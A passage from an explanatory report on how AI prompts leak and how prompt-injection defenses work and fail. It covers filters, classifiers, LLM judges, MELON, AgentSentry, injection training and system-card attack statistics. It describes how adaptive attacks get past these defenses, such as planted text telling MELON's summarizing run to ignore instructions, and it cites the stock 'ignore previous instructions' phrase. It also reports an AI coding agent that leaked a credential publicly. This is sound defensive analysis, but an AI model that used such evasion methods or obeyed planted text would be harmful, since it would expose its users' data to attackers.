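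Providers keep logs to investigate abuse and fix faults, and some of their staff and contractors can read them. How long the logs last depends on the product and the user's settings. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept API outputs (those sent to other companies' software) for 30 days. That August, Anthropic said it would keep consumer chats for up to five years if users allowed it to train on them, and for 30 days if they did not. Google's terms for Gemini at the time let it keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, even after the user deleted them. Providers revise these terms often, so a company has to check the current ones for the exact product it uses.

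Copies of prompts made for testing can last longer than intended. Together AI told customers in *Security event* (2026) that some of their prompts from June and July had leaked. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the company had saved samples of prompts in a private repository for software tests. An AI coding agent then put the credential for that repository into public code, and an outsider downloaded the samples. If Maya's contract had been among them, deleting her chat would not have removed that copy.

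### Court orders

A court can override a provider's normal retention period. In May 2025, the court in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. As Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the order covered temporary chats and API outputs. It did not affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI stored none of their outputs. The duty to save new chats ended that September.

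Magistrate Judge Ona Wang next ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats. OpenAI had picked them at random from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024, leaving out business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI offered to search for relevant conversations instead, but Wang refused. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

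The 20 million chats were to be anonymized, and disclosure in a lawsuit is not publication. But a pasted contract is hard to anonymize, because its terms may identify the companies even without their names. The type of account also mattered. The sample could have included a contract that Maya pasted into a personal ChatGPT account in 2024, but not the same text in her employer's business account.

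### Shared links and open databases

Users sometimes publish their own chats by accident. In the summer of 2025, Google's search results included thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through links. ChatGPT had offered an option to make such links discoverable, which OpenAI then removed. A year later, people found thousands of Claude conversations on Google, whose contents ranged from cryptographic keys to medical records. Anthropic fixed the problem. Staunstrup (2026) notes in *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer* that chats from Meta and Grok had leaked in the same way. Anyone who has a shared link can read the chat and forward the link, so Maya should not use one for a chat that contains a contract.

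Companies have also left whole collections of chats open. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone on the internet could query without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (October 2026) described an open storage area belonging to the AI platform 302.ai, with 17.6 million files that included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Nobody has confirmed malicious access, but others may have found the files before Cybernews did.

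### Keeping sensitive text out of prompts

If Maya never sends a prompt, it cannot leak from any of these places. Hong Kong's government tells its staff not to enter classified or personal data into outside AI platforms. A ban is hard to enforce if employees find the tools useful, so a company also needs to offer an approved alternative.

A company can run the model on its own machines, but it then becomes responsible for securing the logs itself. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and that Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

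Redaction removes sensitive details before a prompt is sent. Software might replace "Harlow" with "SUPPLIER_1", keep the real name on Maya's computer, and restore it in the reply. This works well for names and account numbers, but less well for the contract's prices and penalties, which the model needs to write a useful summary. An unusual product or delivery date may still reveal who the supplier is.

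Data-loss prevention (DLP) software checks what employees are about to send and can warn them or block the message. It may look for patterns, such as the format of a card number, or compare the text with stored fingerprints of confidential documents. Fingerprinting could detect a paragraph copied from the pump contract, but probably not Maya's paraphrase of it. The software also can't check what she types on her personal phone. If it sends prompts to its maker for analysis, that company can read them too and has its own logs of them.

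### Zero-retention contracts

A zero-retention contract reduces how much old data a thief or a court can obtain, but it does not stop an attacker already inside the provider's systems from taking new prompts. In two of the three breaches Dragos found, the stolen requests included some marked for zero retention.

The contract also binds only the company that signed it. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, admitted in November 2026 that its security system had extracted links from forwarded requests, including some marked for zero retention, then stored the links in logs and opened some of them. MiniMax disabled the system on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the links, and said it had found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

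On OpenRouter, opting out of training excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that only store them, so a user has to request zero retention separately. Buying directly from the company that runs the model reduces the number of companies that handle the prompts. Planting a fake credential in some prompts, as Dragos did, can reveal a theft that the provider has missed.

### Confidential computing

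Confidential computing is meant to let a provider run a model without being able to read the prompts. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which can also protect a vector database, and the processor encrypts the TEE's memory. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the chip can produce a signed attestation that it is running the code the customer expects. Maya's software would check the attestation, then encrypt the contract so that only the TEE could open it. For a large model, the graphics processors need similar protection.

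In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places a small device between a memory chip and its slot. The device records the encrypted data passing through, and patterns in that data let the attacker work out secret keys. The equipment costs less than $1,000. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and used such keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for graphics processors. An attacker could then run a model without protection while Maya's software still received a valid attestation.

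Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent attacks requiring physical access, SecurityWeek reported. That is a fair answer about thieves working over the internet, since they can't attach a device to a server. It is less satisfactory for a customer who wants protection from the provider, whose own staff can reach the machines. That customer still has to trust the data center's security.

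Software flaws can expose prompts even without physical access. In November 2026, an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, the program that ran NEAR AI's models, to break into the company, which sells confidential inference. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on November 8 the intruder could have observed requests on one server as it processed them, including those in confidential mode. An attestation shows which program is running, but that program has to decrypt prompts to use them, so an attacker who takes control of it may be able to read them.

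## Filters that inspect prompts, retrieved text and outputs

Encryption and short retention periods limit who can read Maya's prompts, but not what planted text can do to her assistant. A common defense is a guardrail, a filter outside the model that inspects inputs or outputs and blocks or alters some of them. A company can add one at any of four points without changing the model.

A filter on the user's prompt runs before the model does. It can catch an attack that the user types or pastes, and it can remove passwords, but it does not check content that the assistant retrieves afterward, such as an email.

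A filter on retrieved text and tool results does scan that email and can drop it or delete the suspicious sentences before the text enters the context window. Many of these filters don't receive Maya's request along with the email, so they can't determine whether she wanted the assistant to act on it.

A filter on proposed tool calls checks what each call would do. It can flag an attempt to send the pump contract to an unfamiliar address, even if the email that prompted it was polite. The filter is less useful when the harmful call resembles the expected one, such as a refund to the right customer for the wrong amount.

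An output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. It can remove secret keys, or links that would send data to an outsider, but by then any tool calls have already run. The EchoLeak exploit got past Microsoft's filters on both Copilot's incoming content and its answers.

### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest filters use pattern rules, which search for fixed words or formats. *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces anything formatted like a secret key with a label, both in outgoing tool calls and in their results. It also compares commands, file paths and web destinations with lists of forbidden and allowed patterns. A forbidden match overrides an allowed one. The user must approve anything that matches neither list, as well as any command containing encoded text, which could hide a forbidden pattern. Rules are fast and predictable, but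 new wording can get past them.

A trained classifier is a small neural network that has learned from examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each input a score from 0 to 1, and the filter flags anything above a threshold, often 0.5. Many classifiers accept only 512 tokens at a time, so software splits longer documents into pieces. The classifier can still miss a planted sentence when other text surrounds it. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested one classifier that flagged three of four injections when given them alone, but only 2% of the contracts containing those three.

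A language model can also act as a judge. Heimann and colleagues had theirs check whom an instruction was aimed at and what effect it would have. PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove injected text so that the agent can continue with the rest. A judge can use more context than a small classifier, but it costs more to run, and an attacker can write text aimed at the judge as well as the agent.

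Spotlighting marks outside text without blocking it, for example by enclosing Harlow's email in special delimiters or putting an unusual character between its words, and adds an instruction for the model to treat marked text as data. Prompt sandwiching repeats Maya's request after the email, so that her instruction comes last in the context window.

### Finding out what caused a tool call

Other defenses are designed to identify what caused an action. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool results, not the user. Suppose Harlow's email tells the assistant to forward the pump contract. If the assistant tries to forward it in both runs, MELON raises an alarm.

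Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, change the retrieved text as well. Write *h* for the rest of the context, *x* for the user's request, *r* for the retrieved text and *r′* for a version of that text with its commands removed. The defense compares

proposed call = f(h ⊕ x ⊕ r)

test call = f(h ⊕ x ⊕ r′)

If the call disappears when the cleaned version *r′* replaces the retrieved text *r*, the retrieved text caused it. AgentSentry also tries a substitute for the user's request, and it combines the results over several steps in case the planted text takes effect gradually. It doesn't execute any of these test calls. When the test points to the retrieved text, the agent continues from the cleaned version instead of stopping. CausalArmor and AttriGuard use related comparisons. CausalArmor removes segments of outside text to measure their influence, and AttriGuard reruns the agent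 with a weakened version of its tools' output.

In its developers' tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, AgentSentry blocked every attack, and agents still completed 76.1% of their tasks while under attack. It raised false alarms in between 2% and 5% of harmless cases. The method relies on the cleaning step to remove commands without removing information the agent needs. When Maya's assistant tells Tom about the new delivery date, that call also depends on Harlow's email, so the cleaned version has to keep the date. If the attacker plants a false date or price instead of a command, the cleaning step may well keep that too.

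### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's assistant receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. A filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It raises 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones:

share of alarms that are real = 950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

Harmless prompts outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so even the filter's small error rate produces more false alarms than there are attacks. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 harmless prompts. The share of real alarms falls as attacks get rarer. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web, about 8 pages in a million, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

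Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the filter then misses more attacks. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured this on tool results from AgentDojo. At its default threshold, PIGuard, an open classifier, caught about 74% of the injected results and flagged 20% of the harmless ones. When the threshold was raised so that it flagged only 1% of harmless results, it caught 2.1% of the injected ones. A newer classifier from Horizon Labs caught 82.2% at the same false-alarm rate. The table applies these rates to a million items, 1,000 of which are attacks.

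| Filter | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter in the example | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| PIGuard, default threshold | 740 | 260 | 199,800 | 0.4% |
| PIGuard, strict threshold | 21 | 979 | 9,990 | 0.2% |
| Horizon Labs, strict threshold | 822 | 178 | 9,990 | 8% |

False alarms also add up within a task. If each tool result has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, a task with 20 results has an 18% chance of at least one. In a separate set of harmless AgentDojo tasks, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of tool results, enough to interrupt 59.8% of the tasks. PIGuard gave its maximum score, 1.00, to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

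A second filter that checks only what the first one flagged can remove most of the false alarms. If it also caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless text it checked, about 903 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so 90% of alarms would be real. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes, and different models often misclassify the same text.

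Heimann and colleagues tried this on contracts with two Claude models. Haiku 4.5, the cheaper one, read every contract, and Opus 4.8 checked those Haiku flagged. Together they caught 90% of the injections and raised no false alarms on ordinary contracts, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything. Haiku alone flagged 80% of contracts containing a harmless instruction to an AI reviewer, and the second check reduced that to zero.

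A filter's speed and cost limit what a company can check. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters and general models. PIGuard took 0.21 seconds per prompt and cost about $19 per million prompts. GPT-5.2, tested on the different task of spotting harmful replies, took 1.12 seconds and cost $950 per million. If an agent makes 20 tool calls in a row, checking each one adds about 4 seconds at PIGuard's speed and about 22 seconds at GPT-5.2's. Methods like MELON have to run the agent itself again.

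### Tests by people who don't sell filters

Waibl and colleagues, who worked with the French AI safety center CeSIA and were not selling a filter, tested PIGuard and Lakera Guard, a commercial product, on two public collections of prompt injections. PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, while Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with a false-alarm rate of 14.4%. In the jailbreak tests, Lakera Guard flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts, but many of these were deliberately written in the style of a jailbreak, and a company might be willing to block them.

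PIGuard's 92.1% is far above the 2.1% that Liu found, partly because a classifier works best on text like its training examples. The table shows the share of injections that three open classifiers caught when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms. The first three rows come from Liu and the last two from Heimann and colleagues, who work for a company that makes contract-review software.

| Text that the classifier checked | PIGuard | Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Horizon Labs |
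|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, tables and code from the BIPIA benchmark | 95.1% | 10.4% | 37.7% |
| Tool results from AgentDojo | 2.1% | 69.4% | 82.2% |
| Customer-service records from τ-bench | 52.7% | 57.9% | 100.0% |
| Public contracts | 31.3% | 23.9% | 31.5% |
| A company's private contracts | 4.6% | 21.3% | 38.0% |

Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA. The data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in the τ-bench records, but only as short prompts. Their inclusion didn't improve detection, as PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the others. The classifier had apparently learned to recognize whole poisoned emails, but not the same instructions inside product records.

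Contracts are especially difficult for filters because they consist largely of instructions. Heimann and colleagues tested eleven classifiers on 510 public contracts. At their default thresholds, two flagged every contract, while another flagged none but caught almost no attacks. Five simple pattern rules caught 22.2% of the injections with almost no false alarms, and no classifier both caught more injections and raised fewer false alarms.

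Heimann and colleagues then varied the wording of 504 instructions to see what affected the classifiers' scores. Adding the stock phrase telling a model to ignore previous instructions raised Prompt Guard 2's average score from 0.04 to 0.94. Seven of the eleven classifiers scored an instruction lower when it was addressed to an AI system than when it was addressed to "you", even though there is little reason for a contract to address an AI.

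The evidence on judges is better, but the results depend on what the judges have to look for. Claude Opus 4.8 gave every contract a higher score after an injection than before. General models caught at most 69.2% of injections in the *BELLS-O* test, but Waibl and colleagues had asked them to look for harmful content, not injections. Liu's two judges, much smaller models that could see the user's request, caught between 54% and 78% of injections in agent tool results. All of these tests used fixed attacks, so they only show how filters perform against attackers who don't adapt to them.

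### The Attacker Moves Second

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested twelve published defenses against attackers who respond to the defense (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but the new attacks got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

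Their automated attacks all repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, sees how well it works, keeps the best attempts and revises them. There were three versions:

- The search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new variants of the planted text. A second model scored each result from 1 to 10, and the best attempts went back to Gemini with feedback, for up to 800 tries.
- The reinforcement learning attack trained the attacking model itself, so that it became better at breaking a particular defense. It had five attempts per session and 32 sessions for each case.
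- The gradient attack used the target model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. The team found such methods unreliable and used this one against only one defense.

The team also held a public contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's tool calls as it read their text, then try again.

Seven of the twelve defenses could be added to an ordinary agent. The table shows how they did on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The standard attack is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark, and the last column includes only cases where the search attack eventually succeeded.

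| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Standard attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Median tries before success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI's detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Google's Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
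| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard was the hardest filter to evade, but agents using it completed about half as many ordinary tasks. Many of the successful attack texts contained nothing that looked malicious. They presented the harmful action as routine office procedure, such as a log entry that company policy required before a meeting could be rescheduled.

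The attack on MELON exploited its summarizing run. The planted text included an instruction for any system that was only summarizing the file to ignore the instructions, so the summarizing run made no suspicious call for MELON to match. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95%.

Data Sentinel similarly prompts a detecting model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. The reinforcement learning attack got past this defense in every case by finding texts that changed the agent's task but still let the detecting model repeat the secret word.

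The other four defenses did no better. RPO, an optimized safety prompt, failed against 98% of attacks from the reinforcement learning method and 96% from the gradient method. The other three defenses train the model to resist attacks. Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed 100% of the time, and MetaSecAlign failed 96% of the time.

People did better than the search attack, and at least one contestant succeeded in every challenge. In 29 cases that both tried, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants together in 100%. That comparison favors the contestants because hundreds of people had separate chances while the search ran once. The best single person to try all 29 succeeded in 75%.

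Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because their attacks would have failed in most of the test cases. The results therefore apply to defenses that try to recognize or resist malicious text, not to those that limit what the text can affect.

### Attacks that look like ordinary work

Later work explains part of this pattern. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand. They kept the attacker's goal, the text's location and the harmful tool call the same, but made the text read like part of a normal workflow and let the agent take several reasonable steps before the harmful call. The attack success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.3% against PIGuard and from 8.3% to 54.2% against another guardrail, TSGuard.

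They also automated the search for such attacks. A language model proposes when to inject, what method to use and what to write, and the software puts more effort into branches that succeed often and take longer to make the agent deviate. They used the results to train a more resistant agent, but an attacker could run the same search.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether classifiers could detect claims of authority in 8,400 emails. The emails came in pairs that differed in one clause, and only one email in each pair claimed authority for an action. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so neither would be much help to an agent deciding which claims to check.

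### Whether filters raise the attacker's cost

Defenders of filters can reply that no security product stops every attacker. A filter may still be worthwhile if it makes attacks harder and alerts the company to attempts.

The evidence on whether filters make attackers work harder is mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of tries from 13 to 46, while spotlighting raised it only to 14. With GPT-5 Mini, a more resistant model, MELON raised it from 58 to 110, but a program can easily make 110 tries. In the contest, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter probably didn't cause that increase, since different people may have entered the two challenges, but the result doesn't suggest that it slowed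 attackers down.

The search attack received the filter's score after every attempt, but a real attacker who emails Maya usually learns nothing when the email fails. This lack of feedback is the best argument for filters, and it is stronger when the filter is private, because an attacker can download an open classifier such as PIGuard, test hundreds of emails against it, and send Maya only the one that passes.

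The value of a warning depends on what the company does with it. Software should group alarms by source, because thirty flagged emails from the same sender in an hour are much easier to notice than one among thousands of false alarms. Grouping still won't reveal an attacker who practiced elsewhere.

Filters should work best against crude attacks, which make up most of the planted text found on the open web, but recent models already resist many of these attacks without help. Zhao and colleagues tested five current models on three standard sets of injections in web pages and files, and the models resisted at least 92.78% with no defense. Small open models could gain more from filters. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on nine such models in a simulated bank succeeded 82% to 100% of the time. But the simple defenses they tried,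 including keyword filters and spotlighting, mostly failed, and prompt sandwiching made one model about one percentage point worse.

A false alarm is less disruptive if the filter doesn't have to block anything. When an email gets a doubtful score, Maya's assistant could still summarize it, but ask her before sending a message or opening another file in the same session. The company can then set a lower threshold and catch more attacks, because most false alarms won't interrupt Maya unless the assistant is about to do something risky.

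## Models trained to resist injection and how they are tested

Filters are meant to detect attacks from outside the model. Developers also train the model itself to resist them, so that when Harlow's email tells Maya's assistant to forward the pump contract, the assistant ignores the instruction and continues with her request. Models got much better at this in 2026, and at least one company now publishes detailed figures on how often attacks succeed. These figures are easy to misread because the success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model.

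### How developers train resistance

In 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the parts of the context window by source. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then tool results and other outside text. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. The researchers generated examples with a planted instruction and trained the model to reply as if the instruction were absent. Training only on conflicts might teach the model to ignore every lower-ranked request, so the researchers also included harmless ones that it should follow.

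A model can apply this ranking only if it can tell where each part begins, and an attacker may try to forge the markers that show this. StruQ, short for "structured queries", reserves special markers for instructions and data, and uses ordinary software to delete any copies of them from the data before the model runs. It also fine-tunes the model on examples, some of which have an instruction planted in the data, where the correct reply answers only the real instruction. StruQ resembles a parameterized query, except that the model learns to keep instructions and data separate through training, without the enforcement a database provides.

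StruQ's training shows the model good replies. SecAlign, a later method, shows it bad ones too. Each poisoned input *x* comes with a good reply *y⁺*, which does the user's task, and a bad reply *y⁻*, which obeys the planted text. Training reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here *π* is the probability that the model gives a reply, and *π₀* is that probability before training. The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If *β* is 1, both fractions equal 1 at the start, so the bracket is 0, *σ* gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then makes the good reply twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, the bracket becomes log 4, *σ* gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. StruQ lacks the second half of the bracket, so a model it trains can get better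 at the good reply while the bad one stays fairly likely.

Adaptive attackers later broke StruQ and a successor to SecAlign nearly every time. One probable reason is that training on a fixed set of examples mainly teaches a model to resist similar attacks. Developers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning against automated attackers. One model writes injections and is rewarded when they work. The target model trains on the successful ones, and the attacker looks for new ones. OpenAI described such a loop for its Atlas browser in December 2025. Anthropic has said it puts injections into simulated web pages and rewards Claude for refusing to follow them.

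All of these methods mainly teach a model not to follow instructions in outside text, so they help less when an attacker plants a false fact. The instruction hierarchy trains a model to reply as if the planted text were absent, but Maya's assistant can't ignore an email when it has to use the delivery date in it.

### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers at ETH Zurich released AgentDojo, the benchmark used in many of the filter tests, in 2024. It combines 97 user tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and messaging service with attackers' goals to make 629 attack cases. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulation, such as whether money has left the account. An attack counts as a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's specific goal. The benchmark also records whether the agent finished the user's task, since an agent that did nothing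 would otherwise look perfectly safe.

Gray Swan, a security company, built a newer benchmark for indirect injection with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark draws on public competitions in which people attacked leading models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the version used in July had 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and computer use, in which the model operates a screen. The attacks are meant to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, delete files, compromise a system or make a payment.

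The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks from the competition, chosen because they worked well across several models. The main score is the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts, usually 1, 10 or 15. The attacks were strong when people wrote them, but nobody revises them for the model under test.

Gray Swan also makes an adaptive attacker called Shade, which combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Anthropic reports both the share of all Shade's attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeds. The second measure is stricter, since a model facing 200 attempts per scenario can resist more than 99% of all attempts and still fail in a third of the scenarios.

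### The results in late 2026

Developers publish such figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For the September card on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic used a larger Gray Swan set with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. An attacker succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. Most successes came in computer use, where the 15-attempt rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 15-attempt rate of 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

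Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and the contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show that its card again has a section on injection. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes progress in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, which matters because developers often give routine reading to a small model.

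The July card shows the trend most clearly because it reports results for Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on the same tests. Both models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned at length before acting.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Shade attacks on coding, share of attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Shade attacks on computer use, share of attempts | 7.14% | 0.54% |
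| Browser attacks without safeguards, share of attempts | 31.5% | 3.70% |
| Browser attacks with safeguards, share of attempts | 0.08% | 0% |

Two months later, the same Opus 5 scored 4.8% on the Gray Swan benchmark, up from 2.0%. The September set contained 670 newer attacks, and the test conditions had also changed. A score on this benchmark therefore goes out of date as attackers improve, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks in it.

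The comparison with other companies' models needs some caution, partly because Anthropic published the rankings in its own card, although Gray Swan ran the attacks. The other companies' models ran on their public services, which may have had extra protection, while the Claude models had none aimed at injection. If anything, that difference should help the other companies. However, attacks are often tailored to the models that contestants practiced on. Anthropic now leaves those models out, but a new model may share weaknesses with a predecessor that contestants attacked.

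Other developers have published less. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's card had no equivalent of Anthropic's figures by type of task and number of attempts. In a later article on Opus 4.8, it wrote that other companies still did not break down their injection results this way. Without such a breakdown, a buyer can't tell whether a model with a low average rate is weak as a browser agent. Opus 4.8's rate in the browser, for example, was more than four times its rate in coding.

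Anthropic's injection tables show how often safeguards stopped attacks but not how often they interrupted legitimate work, which was the main drawback of the filters tested on AgentDojo. Earlier cards included results from a bug bounty in which people attacked the newest model directly. The July card had no such result for Opus 5 because Anthropic was still setting up the bounty.

### A stronger attacker and an older model

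For the September card, Gray Swan also prepared a new version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows how the new version changed the coding results for models with extended thinking. Probes are filters that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios broken despite probes |
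|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5's resistance fell from 97% of attempts to 9% when only the attacker changed. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios that it used for scoring, and a real attacker wouldn't know the exact task or get 200 tries at it. That objection is reasonable for an attack on Maya's private inbox, but less convincing for a coding agent that anyone can buy. An attacker who wants to poison a popular software package can install the same agent, ask it to set up the package, and practice until something works.

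In the first column, Opus 5's rate against the original attacker rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September because the September tests included a feature of Anthropic's products called fallback. When a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, fallback passes it to the older and less capable Opus 4.8. In these tests Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the valid requests sent to Opus 5, 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to Fable 5. None of Sonnet 5's requests fell back, and its rate hardly changed between the two cards.

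The fallback to Opus 4.8, a safeguard against hacking, had thus made prompt injection more likely to succeed. With the stronger attacker, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came in a request that Opus 4.8 answered instead. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed the planted text in none of them. This is encouraging, but these requests did not look like hacking, so they may have contained the weaker attacks. In principle, an attacker could also trigger the fallback on purpose by planting text that looks like hacking. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

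Fallback did no harm on the fixed Gray Swan benchmark, where Fable 5.1 and the older model had almost the same success rates. The difference may be because Gray Swan trained the original Shade attacker against earlier Claude models, which would make Opus 4.8 an easier target.

The September card also corrects a mistake by Gray Swan, which had labeled some runs "without thinking" even though a changed default setting meant the newer models were thinking. With the right setting, attacks on Opus 5 in computer use succeeded 3.57% of the time without thinking, compared with 0.39% in the July card. The corrected rate with thinking was 0.18%. A developer who turns thinking off to save time or money may lose much of the resistance that the headline figures describe, though fallback could account for part of the change.

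### What zero successes can show

In the July card's browser test, professional testers' attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each, when the safeguards were on. This is the most widely quoted result of the year, and The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved browser-based injection.

A zero in a limited number of trials is compatible with a rate above zero. If attacks succeed in a share *p* of scenarios, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent scenarios is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

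upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 129 scenarios the limit is about 2.3%, so the true rate could be as high as one scenario in 43. Counting all 1,290 attempts would give a limit near 0.23%, but that assumes ten attempts in one scenario are as informative as attempts in ten different scenarios. They are less informative because an attack that fails in a scenario the first time will probably fail there again.

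The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. According to Anthropic's September card, testers developed that version's browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on newer models. No attack got past the safeguards on Fable 5.1 in those 110 scenarios either, which gives a limit of 2.7%. But the attackers had not worked against those safeguards, so they had no chance to look for ways around them. The twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong against attacks that were not designed to beat them.

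The zero is also weak evidence of the model's own resistance, because the test ran with auto mode on. Auto mode combines probes on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and an attack has to get past both. Without these safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 81 scenarios without the safeguards and in one with them. Most of the protection in the browser therefore came from the software around the model, and a developer who calls the model directly, without auto mode, can expect results closer to the unprotected ones.

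### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A low rate per attempt means less if attempts are cheap. Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 attempts in July can be extended to any number of attempts if each one is an independent draw with the same chance of success:

P(success within n attempts) = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^(n/15)

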